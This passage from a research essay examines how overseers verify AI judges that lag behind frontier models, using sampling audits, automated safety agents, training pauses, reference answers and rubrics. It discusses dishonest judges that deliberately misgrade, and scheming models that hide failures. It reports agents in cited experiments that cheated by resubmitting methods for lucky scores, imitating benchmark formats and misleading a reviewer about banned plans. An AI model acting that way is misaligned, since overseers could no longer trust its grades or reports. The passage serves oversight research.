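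Some of the checking can then continue while the judge works. Suppose people re-grade a random 200 verdicts a week. If the judge deliberately misgrades 1% of answers, each week's sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of those verdicts. But if the judge also makes honest mistakes on 10% of answers, the sample will contain about 20 honest mistakes, and one or two deliberate ones may not stand out. If the judge deliberately misgrades only one answer in 10,000, the chance of including one in a week's sample is 2%.

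The main objection to limited trust is that misgrading can itself be the harm overseers worry about. A dishonest judge could use training rewards to influence a model that has far more freedom than the judge does. A developer can discard a bad evaluation and rerun it, but to undo bad rewards, it has to notice the problem and go back to an earlier version of the model. Limited trust is therefore safer for evaluation than for training, and nobody seems to have measured how much time it would save in either.

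#### Automating the work

If growth accelerates, verification has to speed up in proportion just to keep the gap constant. Human staff probably can't speed it up that much alone, so developers will want AI to do much of the verification.

The best evidence that AI can do related work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program. The paper covers ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated beliefs). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the test scores to decide what to try next. The agents could read one another's results. The evaluator disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's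 scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score on the tests the agents were optimising. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a developer could afford far more attempts by agents.

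*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) similarly describes an agent that reduces known safety failures with little human help. Anthropic also found that agents outperformed human researchers at studying how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is close to a trusted judge's situation.

In an experiment with a similar set-up, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch's index, try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A model can therefore improve the behaviour of a slightly stronger one, at least on these ten failures. But the gap here was only 2 points, and a six-month-old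 judge would be 7.5 to 15 points behind.

These agents fixed failures that somebody had already identified and built a test for, but they did not verify that a model could be trusted. Verification also has to deal with failures that no test covers, including any that a scheming model is hiding. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark. They add that some failures may appear only when a model works as an agent for days, and that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

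Fixing failures can make verification harder. Sonnet 5 chose its training data by how well the early version of Opus 4.8 did on the audit, so a good score on that audit is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same score from a model that wasn't trained towards it. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the audit separate from the tests that the agents optimised. To do the same, a developer would need a fresh audit after each round of fixes, and agents could use up good audits faster than people can design them.

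Automation also wouldn't shorten the five-month wait for a clean record. Agents that worked ten times as fast could cut a six-week audit to about four days, but V wouldn't change if the developer had finished the audit before release.

Using an untrusted model to verify a new judge is also circular, because overseers would rely on a model they don't trust to decide whether to trust the judge. If they used only trusted models, the verifiers would be as far behind the frontier as the judge they were trying to replace.

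This circularity arose in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, where Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code, and decided whether suspicious work was cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan, with some cases in more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was a method the paper reports as a success.

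The monitor caught some attempts to mislead it, which is reassuring. But if Opus 4.8 tends to miss its own tricks, the real rate is higher than 2.4%, and the 39 confirmed cases don't show how much higher. Chen and colleagues also say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The circularity is less of a problem when an untrusted model finds a failure, because it can hand over a transcript for people to check. If it finds nothing, overseers have to judge whether it would have found and reported a failure. They could test this by planting some failures, though a scheming model might report those and ignore the real ones. Automation is therefore likely to make it much quicker to reject a bad model than to accept a good one. That still saves some time, since a developer with a single team could drop a bad candidate in the first week and start on the next.

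### Slower growth

A developer can also slow or pause its training of new models so that verification can catch up. This works only if verification continues during the pause. If the people who test models also stop, or move to other jobs, the newest trusted judge will be just as far behind when the pause ends.

According to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. A pause of that length would recover about one thirteenth of a six-month lag. OpenAI's pause followed an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI had traced to its own agents, and was not meant to bring an older judge closer to the frontier.

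The relief from a pause is also temporary. Suppose growth is 15 points a year, V is six months, and the developer verifies its models in parallel. The usual gap is 7.5 points. A two-week pause lowers it to 6.9, because models released before the pause keep passing verification while the frontier stands still. The gap stays at 6.9 until six months after the pause began, when the last model from before the pause becomes the newest trusted judge. No newer model finishes verification for the next two weeks, so the gap climbs back to 7.5 and stays there.

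A six-month pause would close the gap completely, but the gap would still return to 7.5 points within six months of the restart. To keep the gap smaller, the developer has to slow growth permanently or use the pause to make verification faster.

A team that verifies every model in order keeps more of the benefit of a pause in releases. With a release every three months and six months per check, the team falls one generation further behind every six months. If releases stop for six months, it catches up by one generation. When releases resume, it falls behind at the old rate again, but it remains two generations closer to the frontier than it would have been without the pause.

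Under a fixed capability ceiling, a pause only stops the gap from growing, because no newer model will pass verification. It might still be worthwhile if researchers use the time to look for ways to verify models above the ceiling.

A pause in training may also slow growth less than it seems to. Researchers can keep improving their methods and data during the pause, so the first model trained afterwards may be an unusually large step forward that brings back much of the gap.

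The usual objection to slowing down is that competitors won't, but how much this matters depends on what the judge is for. A developer that uses its judge to train its own models can narrow the gap by slowing down alone, because the relevant gap is between its judge and the model it is training. It does lose ground commercially. An outside evaluator that grades every company's models gains little when one company pauses, since the others continue to advance the frontier.

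### A wider tolerable gap

#### Reference answers

An answer key helps most with problems that the judge can't solve, and *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect. The team collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and three people with finance degrees marked each answer correct or incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 13% of answers without a clear verdict and compared the remaining marks with the verdicts of five AI judges.

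The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the people when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if the judge and the people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A human-written answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

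With a human-written reference, GPT-4o judged the questions it couldn't answer almost as well as the ones it could. Its own answers helped only on questions it could already answer. An average over all questions can hide this difference, because a fairly capable judge gets most of them right. As a judge falls further behind, it would face more questions it can't answer, so reference answers should help it more.

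Krumdick and colleagues stress that good references can make a weak judge better than a strong one, but their results show this only when judges graded one answer at a time. On that task, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human references, and GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own references. In pairwise comparison, Qwen reached 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.64. Good references can therefore make up for some differences in capability, but not for every difference on every task.

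The references have to be correct. On questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Such errors are common when models write the references. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 answers that GPT-4 had written for a widely used benchmark and found 15 wrong or inconsistent.

People may not have to write the references themselves. Answers written by GPT-4o and confirmed correct by people worked about as well as human-written ones, with agreement of 0.61 and 0.69, a difference within the margin of error. Checking an answer usually takes less time than writing one, and each question in the finance benchmark that Krumdick and colleagues built took about an hour to create. A developer could have its frontier model draft the references and have people check them.

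This stops working when people can no longer check the drafts. The frontier policy would then be graded against reference answers it wrote itself, and a trusted judge that relied on them would carry any mistakes, accidental or deliberate, into its judgments. Reference answers also work much better for questions with one correct answer than for essays or for deciding whether an agent behaved well.

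#### Tools, rubrics and panels

Tools can do parts of the job that a weak judge does badly. A judge that can run a program doesn't have to predict what the program will do. A proof checker applies the same rules to a formal proof no matter how capable its author is, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Web search can supply facts a judge doesn't know, as it did for Qwen3-14B.

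Suppose a judge rejects only 17% of wrong answers, and a tool catches 60% of the ones it misses. Together they reject 67%, which is close to what Qwen2.5-72B rejected alone when judging a much weaker policy's mistakes. But a real tool might catch less than 60%, because a mistake subtle enough to get past the judge may also get past the tool. During training, the policy can also learn which mistakes the tool never catches.

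A developer can also make a judge more reliable by changing how they use it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges for consistency by having them compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, once in each order. On the harder version, where all six answers came from the same model, even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of the pairs when the order changed.

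Having the judge write a rubric for each question and use it for every pair reduced inconsistency by 16.1% and took little extra compute. A panel of three weaker models was 13% less inconsistent than its best member on the easier version, but only 4% less on the harder one. Having several copies of one small model discuss the verdict made it 69% more inconsistent on the harder version, though discussion helped a larger model. In the debates that Engels and colleagues ran, by contrast, the judge does not take part in the argument.

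None of these methods changes the judge's weights, so overseers can keep most of the verification they have already done. Letting a judge abstain when its confidence is low has the same advantage. But rubrics and panels help only modestly, and a panel of old trusted models may agree on a wrong answer because none of them can detect the mistake.

#### Models trained to judge

A developer could train a small model to grade. Ideally, this would make it a much better judge without making it much better at anything else, so it would stay below the capability ceiling. In the terms Engels and colleagues use, its rating as an overseer would rise while its general ability stayed the same.

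Feng and colleagues compared six such judges with the general-purpose models they started from, again on the harder version of their test. Five were more consistent. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter JudgeLRM, which gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs, up from 69% for its starting model. The 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM improved from 82% to 64%.

Feng and colleagues suspect that the training data contained flawed judgments and that these misled the smaller model more easily. Size can't be the whole explanation, because M-Prometheus-3B, which started from the same 3-billion-parameter model but was trained differently, went from 69% to 49%. Small models can apparently benefit from this kind of training, but a developer can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on a smaller one.

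A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. One that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent but often wrong. Across 13 general-purpose models, the more consistent judges did make fewer errors on a benchmark with known answers. But this might not hold for a specially trained judge, which could have learned to apply a bias consistently.

Training a judge also adds to V, because overseers have to verify the changed model. They may have to do so repeatedly, since specialised judges like those Singh and colleagues trained become outdated as policies improve. Retraining also requires fresh data with correct labels, which are hardest to get for the frontier policy's most difficult work.

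M-Prometheus-3B had the best result that Feng and colleagues report for a 3-billion-parameter judge, but it still gave inconsistent verdicts on 49% of the harder pairs, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model.
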